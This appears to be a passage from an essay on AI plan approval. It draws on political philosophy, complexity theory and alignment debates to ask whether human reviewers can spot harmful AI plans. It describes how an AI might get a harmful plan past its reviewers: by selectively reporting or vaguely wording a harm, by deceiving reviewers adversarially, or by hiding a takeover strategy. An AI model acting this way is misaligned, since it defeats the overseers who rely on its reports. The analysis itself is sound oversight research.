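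Popper also objected to fixing an ideal in advance because people's aims change. Building an ideal society takes a long time, and a blueprint that many people wanted when they adopted it may appeal to them less halfway through. If they then choose a new goal, their earlier work may have taken them further from it. He feared that planners would prevent such changes of mind by suppressing criticism. Shankar and colleagues saw a similar problem on a smaller scale when people revised their criteria while grading a model's answers.

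For plan approval, Popper's explanation matters more than his conclusion. He says evils are easy to discuss because people are living through them. Nobody has yet lived through a harm that an AI predicts, so the reviewer has only a description of it, much as with an ideal. If the plan would cause a famine, the reviewer can draw on what survivors of other famines have said, but Popper's argument gives little reason to expect agreement about a kind of harm that no one has experienced.

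Popper relied on experience in other parts of his politics too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. Democracy does this by letting voters dismiss a government without bloodshed, even if they disagree about the ideal ruler. He also favored small reforms that planners can test and adjust, and compared public policy to science, which in his view advances by eliminating false theories. But voters dismiss a government after living under it, and scientists can test a theory without risking everything on it. An irreversible plan can be tried only once, so a reviewer has to find the error before then.

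Popper's principle also shows why a negative goal makes a poor specification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called his view "negative utilitarianism", meaning that politics should aim mainly to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. He thought that stating demands negatively made ethics clearer. That may be sound advice for a health minister, who would never consider killing the population to end disease. In Armstrong's example, a program asked to prevent human suffering lists that plan. The instruction names an evil that everyone recognizes but leaves out almost everything else people care about.

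The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends a claim that readers might easily mistake for Popper's. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) argues that people can identify injustices and work to remove them without first knowing what a perfectly just society would be. He says Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the Parisians who stormed the Bastille weren't trying to bring about perfect justice, but they could see injustices that they might overcome. Frances Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that he thinks people can judge whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would look like. In another of his analogies, described in an openDemocracy article, knowing that Everest is taller than both Mount Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley doesn't help people find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than McKinley.

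These analogies support the top row of the table over the bottom one, because they illustrate how a person can judge the cases in front of them without a complete standard. They don't show that bad outcomes are easier to recognize than good ones, since someone who can tell which picture is worse can also tell which is better. Sen calls a sense of injustice a signal that needs critical examination, and says that an inclination to praise needs the same examination.

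Ranking one outcome above another also doesn't mean approving of the better one. Suppose one rescue kills the mother and another kills both the mother and a firefighter. The reviewer can rank them immediately without accepting either. Sen grants that some comparisons have no settled answer. His example is Marx, who saw a case for giving workers the product of their labor and a case for distributing goods according to need, and recognized that the two conflict. Reasoning may not eliminate either claim, so two careful reviewers could disagree about a plan even if neither had made a mistake.

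Critics reply that some comparisons need an ideal. The debate uses John Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which works out what a just society would be like, and nonideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust one. Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, defends a role for the ideal. These critics argue that without one, people can't tell whether removing an injustice today will make things better or worse in the long run.

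Sen's mountain example also supports an objection to his argument. A traveler who moves from Kilimanjaro to McKinley has reached a higher peak but is now farther from Everest. That doesn't matter if the traveler only wants to be higher today, but a traveler who hopes to reach the top of Everest eventually and can make only a few more journeys needs to know where it is before choosing the next one. Having an ideal doesn't guarantee a good route, since people may disagree about the ideal or have no way of reaching it. Still, the objection matters for a reviewer who approves plans one after another, because each plan might improve on the last while the series leads to an outcome the reviewer would never have chosen.

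### Can people agree on the worst evil?

The political theorist Judith Shklar tried to build a politics on one evil, cruelty. In *Putting Cruelty First*, Shklar (1982) defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear, and asks what follows from treating it as the worst thing people do. The question came from a Catholic friend, who hated cruelty but objected to ranking it above every other evil. For a believer like him, pride must rank first because it is a rejection of God. Shklar concedes that most people might agree about right and wrong but still "differ enormously" in how they rank the vices.

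Shklar later sounded more confident that people agree about cruelty. Katharina Kaufmann's *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* quotes a 1989 essay in which Shklar describes cruelty and the fear it inspires as an evil that "all of us know and would avoid if only we could". This is compatible with her earlier statement. Shklar's friend knew that cruelty was evil and would have rejected a cruel plan as quickly as she would. Their disagreement about ranking would matter only if every available plan involved some evil and they had to accept one. So reviewers with different values may work well together while they can reject every option, but stop agreeing when they have to choose one.

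Shklar treated the avoidance of cruelty as only a first principle. Michael Walzer argues in *On Negative Politics* that even this principle depends on a view of the good. If people wanted only to stay alive, the best response to a tyrant would sometimes be to surrender or hide. They resist because they are also defending a way of life, with its families, property, religion and expectations. The cruelty they fear includes exile, betrayal and the breakup of families, and these harms take different forms in different societies.

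A reviewer from outside a community may not recognize a harm to it. A plan might move every household in a village to a larger house in another town. Someone who reads the plan without knowing the village sees better housing, while a resident who reads it sees that grandparents will no longer live near the children they look after. The resident recognizes the loss because they know what was good about the old arrangement. In such cases, recognizing a bad outcome requires some knowledge of what is good, although that knowledge can be tacit and doesn't have to amount to a specification.

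Removing a known evil doesn't necessarily produce the good that people expected. Walzer recalls that many economists thought Eastern Europe would get market economies once governments lifted the restrictions on business. When governments did, there were fewer entrepreneurs than the economists had assumed, because entrepreneurs need learned habits. A reviewer could confirm that a plan abolished every restriction on a list and still be wrong about the society that would follow.

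### Strong reactions and accurate ones

Bad events tend to affect people more than good ones of similar size, which psychologists call negativity bias. Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist whom Shklar discusses at length, described something similar in himself when he wrote that his horror of cruelty did more to make him merciful than any example of mercy could. A reviewer with this tendency might hesitate over one disturbing sentence in an otherwise attractive plan, which is what a designer would want.

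But the tendency to weigh harms heavily can only act on something the reviewer has already noticed and taken to be bad. It also makes people more inclined to say no, which can look like better judgment when it isn't. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10 percent of acceptable ones. They then start tossing a coin before reading each plan and reject the plan unread if it lands heads. The coin gives them no information about the plans, but they will now catch 95 percent of the bad ones, because they reject half unread and catch 90 percent of the rest. They will also reject 55 percent of acceptable plans.

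A test of whether people recognize bad outcomes better than good ones has to count both false approvals and false rejections. Evidence that bad things affect people's feelings, memories or choices more strongly than good things doesn't measure either error. The effect may also depend on the question people are asked, since possible losses influenced Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers when they chose between bets but not when they priced them.

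People can also feel strong revulsion at the wrong thing. In Shklar's account, Montaigne observed that Europeans recoiled from cannibals who ate the dead, while they tortured the living. He thought people called a custom barbaric mainly because it was unfamiliar. Whole societies can overlook serious harms, as a later section discusses, but his example also shows the opposite error of condemning something because it is strange. A capable planner's best ideas may be very unfamiliar, and a reviewer might reject some of them for that reason alone.

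### Good outcomes that rule out better ones

Some losses give a reviewer nothing bad to react to. For example, doctors might control a disease with a daily pill made from a rare plant. An AI proposes to harvest every remaining plant and make enough pills to keep all current and future patients comfortable. It accurately tells the reviewer that nobody will suffer or die early from the disease. But the harvest would permanently prevent researchers from using the living plants to develop a cure that would also have worked against many other diseases.

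The harm, if it is one, lies in the difference between this future and another one. Write *u* for how good an outcome is by the reviewer's standards, and let *o\** be the best outcome that people could still have reached before the plan went ahead. The loss is

*u(o\*) − u(o(p)).*

Even a perfect description of *o*(*p*) gives only the second term. The reviewer could read about every patient's life under the plan without learning that a cure had been possible. The reviewer therefore also needs an ideal, or at least some idea of what else is possible, as Sen's critics maintain.

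People may disagree about whether such an outcome is unacceptable. Popper thought we have a moral reason to relieve suffering, but no similar reason to make someone happier who is already doing well. He might have seen little wrong with the pills if they prevented all the suffering from the disease. Someone who cares about how good the future could be would consider the plan a very large mistake. Anyone using the set *A* of acceptable outcomes has to decide whether it includes every outcome that is good enough or excludes those that give up something much better.

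A reviewer who can't foresee the missing cure may still notice that the plan is permanent. The system could be required to list the options each plan would close off and to present a reversible version beside it. For example, harvesting half the plants would keep most of the patients well for now and leave time to find out what else the plants can do. The reviewer would then have a reason to pause without having to imagine the cure. But the list will still be incomplete if the system doesn't know about the cure either.

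### When saying no is safe

Recognizing bad outcomes is most useful when rejecting a plan leaves things as they are and people can tolerate that. A reviewer can then reject a plan because they are uneasy or confused, without proving it harmful. If the plan was good, people lose only the benefit it would have brought.

Suppose that, compared with rejecting, approving an acceptable plan gains *G* and approving a bad one loses *L*. If *q* is the chance that the plan is bad, approval is worthwhile on average only when

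*q < G / (G + L).*

If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, the reviewer should reject a plan unless the chance that it is bad is below 1 percent. A reviewer who rejects many good plans can then be acceptable, and a negativity bias might even help.

Montaigne took a similar approach to politics. Shklar reports that when he was mayor of Bordeaux, he did as little as possible and defended this as the least harmful option. He thought most laws were contemptible but feared that changing them would bring something worse. But he was living through a civil war, so people were not at peace even when he did nothing.

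Popper and Sen stressed how easily people recognize evils because they wanted people to act against existing ones. Plan reviewers use the same ability mainly to prevent action. Poverty and chronic hunger continue while reviewers reject plans to end them, so this is a good use of the ability only if the present situation is tolerable or someone can still find a better plan in time.

In the burning building, rejecting so many good rescues is not tolerable. If the mother will certainly die unless someone acts, a rescue with a 50% chance of killing her is worth approving, provided it endangers nobody else and there is no time to find a better one. The reviewer who tosses a coin before reading would reject 55 of every 100 good rescues, and the mother would die in the fire each time.

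## Does it help that checking a solution is often easier than finding one?

To approve a plan for good reason, a reviewer has to conclude that nothing in it is seriously wrong. Many supporters of plan approval think people can do this even for plans they couldn't have devised, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. They often have in mind computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve different kinds of problems. The theory includes a famous conjecture along these lines, but it covers only problems that come with a written test for a correct answer. Designers turn to plan approval because they don't have such a test.

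### Fifty numbers and a target

Suppose someone has a list of 50 whole numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to a given target. Each number can be in the sum or out of it, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tried a million subsets per second would need almost 36 years to try them all. But anyone given the right subset can confirm it with pencil and paper in at most 49 additions.

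Cleverer methods help when the list is short enough. A program can split the list in half, compute the roughly 34 million possible sums in each half, and look for one sum from each half that together make the target. That takes a modern computer seconds. With 200 numbers, though, each half has about 10³⁰ possible sums, and no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest lists. Checking a proposed subset still takes at most 199 additions.

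Complexity theorists call a program fast if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or its cube. They then sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that a fast program can answer.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast program can check.
- co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such evidence.

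The subset problem is in NP because the subset itself is the evidence. Write *x* for the list and its target, *w* for a proposed subset, and *V* for the program that adds up *w* and compares the total with the target. Then

*the answer to x is yes exactly when some short w gives V(x, w) = yes.*

A problem can be in NP and still be as easy to solve as to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer directly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, the subset problem has no fast method, since a fast method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

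Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. Cook applies the same idea to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less when people can check its answers far more easily than they could produce them.

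### When the answer is no

Suppose that no subset of the 50 numbers adds up to the target. Sometimes this can be proved in one sentence, as when all the numbers are even and the target is odd. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every such list, and most researchers think there isn't one. A partial search doesn't prove it either, and even a trillion failed attempts would cover less than a thousandth of the subsets.

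A reviewer who approves a plan needs a "no" of this kind, because a plan is safe only if none of the futures it could lead to is catastrophic. As the previous section explained, this is harder to establish than a single defect. The difficulty can arise even with a careful reviewer and an honest system, because complexity theory allows for safe plans that have no short proof of safety.

This is a similarity of form, and no theorem shows that reviewing plans is as hard as the subset problem. It could be harder in some ways. The discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, includes the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message that would end the world. One commenter compares this to co-NP, because showing someone the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that there is no message. The same commenter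 thinks it may be harder still to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world. The reviewer would have to consider how other people might respond, what the system could do next, and so on, as in a chess game.

### A person in place of the test

Checking a subset is easy partly because success is clearly defined: the subset must add up to a given number, which anyone can confirm by addition. The definition of NP requires a criterion this explicit, since *V* has to be a written procedure that a machine can run. In plan approval, a person does the checking instead of a procedure like *V*.

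Designers use a reviewer because they don't think anyone can write a verifier *V* for plans. If someone could, *V* would be a specification, and the system could test its own plans against it. So the conjecture that P ≠ NP applies most directly to cases that don't need a reviewer.

A comment under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, illustrates the difference with someone shopping for a refrigerator. The shopper wants the one that is best by their own long-term values but can't write a test for that. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper wouldn't provide a test, because what people say they want and what they choose can both differ from what they value in the long run. Another commenter objected to calling this a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting all the ways to make a long logical formula true is hard in that sense, but anyone can describe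 a slow way to do it, by trying every combination. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for choosing the refrigerator, so a faster computer wouldn't help as it would with the formula.

People may still be good at checking without a written test, as they are at recognizing familiar faces. But the evidence for that has to come from studying people's judgments, because a conjecture about programs that run written tests doesn't cover human judgment.

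Complexity theorists also compare the difficulty of finding and checking for the same kind of computer. In plan approval, a machine does the finding and a person does the checking. Even if checking is easier than finding for both, a capable machine could still find plans that no person can check. Simple checking also becomes impractical for a person when there is enough of it. Someone who takes ten seconds over each addition can check a subset of 50 numbers in about eight minutes. A subset of a million numbers would take them almost four months without sleep, although a complexity theorist would call both tasks easy.

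### Finding, judging and writing the standard

The claim that checking is easier than finding compares two tasks, but approving a plan also involves a third, writing the standard it is checked against. The difficulty of each task can vary from case to case.

| | Find a good one | Judge a proposed one | Write the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subset that adds up to a target** | Hard | Easy | Easy |
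| **Comfortable chair** | Takes a skilled maker | Easy, at least at first | Hard |
| **Diet that makes people healthier** | Hard, though anyone can suggest one | Takes years | Fairly easy |
| **Program without security holes** | Hard | Often harder | About as hard as writing the program |

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that diet is good for the general population. A reviewer would struggle to judge it because the results aren't available yet. The difficulty has little to do with values, since people broadly agree on what it means to be healthy.

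Writing the standard can be hard even for something technical like software. A comment under Wentworth's 2024 post describes outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large amount of code. Programmers can use tools to prove that a program does what a formal statement requires, but in practice, writing the statement takes at least as much work as writing the code. Even then, a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

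Wei also lists tasks whose solutions are little or no easier to check than to find. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. This should concern people who review plans, because a plan's description can also contain many claims. If it contains 500 predictions, the system can write them in seconds, but a reviewer might need weeks to check them all.

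Plan approval is most attractive when a plan, like the chair, is much easier to judge than to define. A plan whose effects take decades to appear is more like the diet, because its reviewer may know exactly what they want but be unable to tell whether the plan will provide it.

### The argument over powerful systems

AI researchers relied on the idea that checking is easier than finding before they debated it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes using feedback from users to learn what they want, so that nobody has to write it down. In slides from 2019, Leike lists two assumptions behind the approach: that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior.

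Leike made this claim about many tasks, not all, and acknowledged on another slide that some are hard to evaluate. For those, the researchers hoped to train AI systems to help the user with the evaluation. *New safety research agenda*, a 2018 announcement of the proposal, explains that if evaluation is easier than behavior, this could let people start with simple tasks and work up to more complex ones. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if a language model identifies a line and describes the bug there, they can much more easily judge whether the model is right. A later section covers experiments with this kind of help.

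Leike's assumption is about outcomes. Someone who watches a robot stack blocks can see whether the tower is standing. A plan reviewer has to decide before anything has happened, so even an excellent judge of outcomes could approve a bad plan because they, or the system, predicted its outcome wrongly.

Yudkowsky thought that checking would fail for the systems where it mattered most. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that people could not tell from inspecting a very powerful system's output whether its real-world results would be good. He also argued that scientists can normally correct their mistakes through unlimited retries, but people would have to get such a system right on the first critical try.

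Paul Christiano replied the same year that the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that verifying work is much easier than generating it in almost every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, the answers included recognizing a good computer science paper, confirming that general relativity explains what physicists have observed, and testing whether someone has built a good graphics chip.

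Some of these examples depend on running an experiment. Engineers can test a chip by using it, and physicists can compare a theory with measurements. The reviewer of an irreversible plan can't run such a test, so the closest example is the computer science paper, where a reader may have only the argument to judge by. Readers can miss a flaw in an argument for years, even when nobody is trying to fool them. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Another objection in the discussion was that people without expertise don't know what to ask. They can see that a program runs, for example, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could later change it safely.

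### The program that halts

Wentworth thought that people believe checking a solution is easier than finding one because they have the wrong problems in mind. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P and NP are different, that only supports what he called "rather a less impressive claim", that checking is easier than finding *when checking is easy*.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, since the program can print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every program, whether it halts.

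A commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can satisfy the request by making a pile twelve inches tall. A customer who gets a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments to check it, and might have to ask what "tall" means for a pile of sand, but they could ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for another.

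Other commenters thought Wentworth had changed what "generate" means. In the subset problem, the list and the target are fixed, and the solver has to find an answer. In the halting example, the generator invents the program and can pick one whose answer is obvious, while the checker has to handle every program. One commenter argued that if both face the same yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the evidence and use the finder's method. The argument is mathematically sound, but a human reviewer can't use the planner's method if the planner is more capable than they are.

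Prime numbers give a milder version of the counterexample. Multiplying two large primes gives a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product would find this very hard to confirm, because they would have to factor it. If whoever made the number also provides the two primes, checking is quick. So how easy an answer is to check can depend on what the generator provides with it.

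A reply to the sand-pile comment argued that checking becomes hard when the generator wants to deceive, because the checker has to be right about whatever arrives and an adversary will look for cases that fool them. A customer who can tell that a pile is borderline will ask for a taller one, but an adversary would deliver something the customer is wrongly sure about. The reply also said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

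The commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under those conditions either. A meaningful chance of catching fraud is often enough, and the commenter thought the same was true of work that people delegate to AI. That standard is reasonable for routine tasks, where a company can recover from a mistake and investigate its cause, but not for a plan that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because even a reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad plans lets far too many through.

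They also disagreed about how much it helps when someone points out the flaw. Checking that a program has no security holes is very hard, but if a person or an AI correctly identifies one, confirming it is usually easy. The defender of checking asked for examples of holes that remain hard to confirm after someone points them out. The defender had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common. The contest is decent evidence about tricks that human programmers have invented, but weaker evidence about tricks a more capable system might find.

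Confirming each flaw that a helper reports also doesn't establish that none remain. As another commenter noted, a developer can keep fixing the bugs that an AI points out and still have no good reason to believe it when it finally reports that the code is fine. That report is a negative claim, like the claim that no subset adds up.

### Is checking easy, or only easier?

Two years later, Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this question. His best guess was that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, not just easier than generating. Wentworth thinks it is usually hard. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little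 reason to fix them. He expects the same to happen when people delegate safety research to AI systems, because the people won't know what to look for.

Wentworth didn't offer a survey of household goods to support this, and one commenter reported the opposite experience: learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features they hadn't appreciated. Another pointed out that it is much easier to tell whether a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth answered that he had often gotten a sore neck from a badly positioned chair, desk or screen without noticing anything wrong when he sat down. Someone who sits in a chair for a minute can judge only how it feels for that long, so the chair is a weaker example of easy recognition than it seems.

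Several readers disputed Wentworth's account of Christiano's view. One who said they shared that view answered that the claim is only that checking is *easier*, so hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against it only if people could build a better refrigerator more easily than they could notice the flaws. Another wrote that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy and considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Christiano didn't reply, so the post is better evidence of Wentworth's views than of Christiano's.

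Plan approval requires checking to be easy enough for a person to do reliably, which doesn't follow from checking being easier than designing. If designing a new virus treatment would take a person a thousand years and checking it properly would take fifty, checking is twenty times easier but still impractical. The relative ease of checking matters more when someone is deciding whether to delegate at all. A person who would otherwise have to design the treatment alone may be better off checking another person's design, even badly. But that comparison omits the option of doing nothing, which a reviewer often has and which may be much safer than using a design that nobody has properly checked.

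One critic accused Wentworth of showing only that some properties are hard to check, then treating most of the important ones as hard to check too. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the broader claim, because a single property can make delegation unsafe if people can't check it and can't survive without it. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" applies to new situations the way ours does. Missing a flaw in a plan can be more serious than missing one in a chair, because the reviewer may not get a chance to correct it.

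People can recognize a bad outcome and still be unable to judge the work that led to it, as another example in the same discussion shows. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and the company can launch it only once. If the launch fails, everyone can see that it failed, but the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether they did their job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. A reviewer who sees a plan one step at a time is worse off than this worker, because the outcome isn't known yet.

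### Asking for plans that are easy to check

The sand-pile reply suggests that reviewers could reject any plan they can't check, which would limit the system to plans they can. The same rule would handle most of the programs in the halting problem. Nobody can check every program, but a program with no loops and no calls to itself always finishes. With the 50 numbers, a person who chooses the list can make all of them even and the target odd, then prove in one sentence that no subset adds up to the target.

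Engineers already rely on this idea. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of it is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler formatting language that lets visitors make text bold or add a link but not do much damage. A commenter under Wentworth's 2022 post gave this example and added that some people still have to write HTML for those sites. Code reviewers check their work, but they partly rely on the writers' good intentions and on the company's ability to fire or sue someone who does harm, which might do little to deter an AI system.

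Let *E* be the set of plans that a reviewer can reliably check in the time available, and *G* the set of plans that would do the job acceptably. The rule is useful only if some plans are in both sets. A plan to do nothing, for example, is often in *E*, but it isn't in *G* because it wouldn't cure anyone. If one in 10,000 plans in *G* is also in *E*, a system that can generate a million plans in *G* should find about 100 that the reviewer can check. If no plan is in both, the reviewer has to either give up the goal or approve a plan they haven't properly checked.

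The reviewer also has to know which plans are in *E*. A machine can confirm that a program has no loops, but there is no such test for whether a person has understood a plan. A commenter under Wentworth's 2024 post distinguished between work that reviewers know they are unsure about and work that they feel sure about but have misjudged. Reviewers can reject the first kind or ask for an explanation, but the rule gives them no reason to reject a plan they don't realize they've misunderstood. The commenter thought such mistakes were rare with good reviewers, and that a few wouldn't matter in a process designed to tolerate errors. A process can't tolerate errors in that way when a plan is irreversible, and a system that favored plans that *look* simple could make the mistakes more common.

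For plans in the physical world, the nearest thing to a ban on loops might be a ban on unfamiliar methods and on steps that people can't undo. In the burning building, a rescue by ladder is easy to check because firefighters have done many and know what goes wrong. The ban would also rule out exploding the gas main, even if nobody had thought of that plan. But people often want a very capable AI because the familiar methods have failed. The strictest version of the ban would exclude every new cancer drug, because a new drug has no track record when the system first proposes it. A looser version might allow a small trial, so that people could see some of the outcome before approving the rest.

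### What a mechanical checker changes

Checking can become easier if someone does part of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming problem. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written good enough tests, a machine can check solutions in seconds. Writing the tests is the same as writing a specification, at least for one problem, and the checking is only as good as the tests. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. Users can't tell from using it whether it is leaking their passwords, though, and tests that cover only what users see won't detect a leak either.

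Mathematical proofs show the difference a complete mechanical check makes. Suppose an AI model writes hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, some with proofs in ordinary prose and others with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step against fixed rules. A mathematician has to follow a prose proof line by line, as Kempe's readers did, and can overlook the same kind of gap. With a Lean proof, the mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. It doesn't matter how persuasive the model's explanation is or whether the model tends to mislead people, because the explanation isn't part of what the software checks.

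A person still has to confirm the formal statement. In mathematics this is often manageable, because the terms have exact definitions and the statement may be only a few lines long, even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages. A proof that a plan is safe would need a formal statement of what counts as a catastrophe and an accurate model of the world. The refrigerator shopper has the same problem on a small scale. An AI might give them a formal proof that one refrigerator is best by their long-term values, and software could confirm every step. But the proof would rest on assumptions about those values, and the shopper doesn't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right.

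Mechanical checks also affect what AI systems become good at. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training goes best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a checker can judge each solution in seconds and many at once, the scores closely track quality, and it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. His example is Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly guesses and checks. It has tackled problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, where a computer can measure every attempt.

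Human review of plans does badly on most of these points. It is slow, two reviewers may disagree, and one reviewer's verdict can depend on which plans they saw earlier. If Wei is right, AI systems will improve faster at the parts of planning that a machine can score, such as cost and speed, than at avoiding harms that only a person would recognize. Plans might then keep improving on every available measure while the unmeasured harms remain as common as before.

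Designers can still use mechanical checks to reduce a reviewer's workload. For example, a hospital could have software compare every dose in a proposed treatment with a table of safe limits and reject any plan that exceeds them. Doctors could then spend their time on questions the table doesn't cover, such as whether an elderly patient would accept six months of nausea for a small chance of living longer.

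## What if the description of a plan leaves out the harm?

A reviewer with sound standards who reads every word correctly can still approve a disaster if the description doesn't mention it.

### From the outcome to the page

Suppose a city asks an AI to clear its traffic. The AI finds a plan that closes forty junctions, makes a hundred streets one-way and retimes the traffic lights, which would cut the average journey by 30 percent. The closures would also cut one district off from the nearest hospital. Ambulances would take twelve minutes to get there instead of eight, and some patients would die as a result. A reviewer who knew this would ask for a different plan. But the delay can drop out at any of four steps between the outcome and the verdict:

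1. The AI predicts what the plan would do. If its model of the city treats every vehicle as an ordinary car, it won't predict the delay.
2. It selects some of the predicted results to report. It may have predicted the delay but report only journey times, fuel use and cost, because the city asked about traffic.
3. It puts the selected results into words. "Some service vehicles will follow revised routes" is true, but few readers would take it to mean that patients will die.
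4. The reviewer reads the description. The exact delay may be on page 140, where the reviewer skims past it.

Write *ô*(*p*) for the outcome the AI predicts, *s* for the selection and *w* for the wording. Then the description is

*d(p) = w(s(ô(p))).*

Later steps can't restore information that an earlier step lost. If the AI never predicts the delay, careful selection and plain wording won't add it to the description. If a harmless plan and a deadly one end up with the same description, a reviewer who has only that description can't tell them apart.

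In all four cases the reviewer approves the plan and the ambulances are late, but each failure needs a different repair. A better model of the city would fix the first failure but not the second, where the AI predicted correctly but didn't report it. Investigators could tell these two apart afterwards if the city had kept the AI's full predictions as well as the page. The fourth failure is the reviewer's, and the next section deals with it.

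### Twenty facts out of two hundred

Some selection is unavoidable, because any large plan has more consequences than a person could read about. Suppose that whether the traffic plan is acceptable depends on 200 yes-or-no facts, such as whether ambulances slow down, whether children can still cross the road to school and whether the shops on closed streets survive. If the description settles 20 of these facts, the other 180 can combine in

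*2¹⁸⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁵⁴*

ways, and every combination fits the description. The reviewer has to give all of them the same verdict.

This number makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because most of the combinations are very unlikely. People reading a plan assume that whatever it doesn't mention will stay roughly the same, and they are mostly right when the plan comes from another person. A human engineer whose design cut off a hospital would probably notice and mention it. Suppose each of the 180 unmentioned facts has a 99.9 percent chance of turning out acceptably, independently of the others. The chance that all of them turn out acceptably is 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 84 percent. If each has only a 99 percent chance, the combined chance falls to about 16 percent.

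The assumption is less safe when a powerful search has produced the plan. The search will change anything if doing so shortens journeys, including things the reviewer takes for granted. For example, the plan could reduce traffic by making the streets so confusing that elderly people stop going out. A reviewer who reads only that journeys are 30 percent faster would have no reason to suspect this.

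### Choosing what a summary should include

This problem is central to Armstrong's case against tool AI, meaning systems that recommend plans but don't carry them out. *Tools versus agents* points out that the best plan for a superintelligent AI would be a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a research lab and emailing a politician, or perhaps just a series of commands to type. It wouldn't literally be "kill all humans", and each step could look innocuous. Likewise, nobody could work out the ambulance delay by reading a list of forty junctions. The reviewer has to rely on the AI's summary of the steps' combined effect, so someone has to tell the AI what makes a summary good.

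One option is to define a good summary by how people react to it. Armstrong's example is a rule that people in the future would agree the summary was good. Depending on what counts as agreement, the AI could satisfy this rule with a plan that kills everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", or with one that rewires people's minds until they agree. The other option is to state what a good summary must cover. If these requirements leave out something like human autonomy, a plan can sacrifice autonomy without the summary mentioning it. Armstrong concludes that the criteria for summaries "take the place of" the utility function, the written statement of human values that designers had hoped to avoid.

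Designers can't easily solve this problem by asking people to recognize the most faithful of several summaries, because people would already need to know what the plan would do. They could practice on toy problems where they do know, but Armstrong saw no guarantee that the results would carry over to plans that affect the whole future of humanity. The best he could suggest was spot-checking summaries, which he thought was a weak safeguard but better than letting an agent act freely.

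His comparison with a utility function probably goes too far. A utility function has to specify how much everything matters, including how many minutes of ambulance delay are worth a shorter commute for everyone else. A summary only has to mention both, and the reviewer can weigh them. In the example with 200 facts, the designers of a summary need a list of 200 topics, whereas a complete specification has to rate all 2²⁰⁰ combinations. But the designers still have to anticipate every topic that could matter, and people forget things when they write lists.

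One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky meant one whose reasoning people could inspect, perhaps using simpler AI systems to monitor the more complex ones. Another replied that most available methods were already fairly opaque, even for filtering spam. Inspection would help when the AI has predicted the ambulance delay but not reported it, although the AI's full reasoning could be as unreadable as Deep Blue's search tree.

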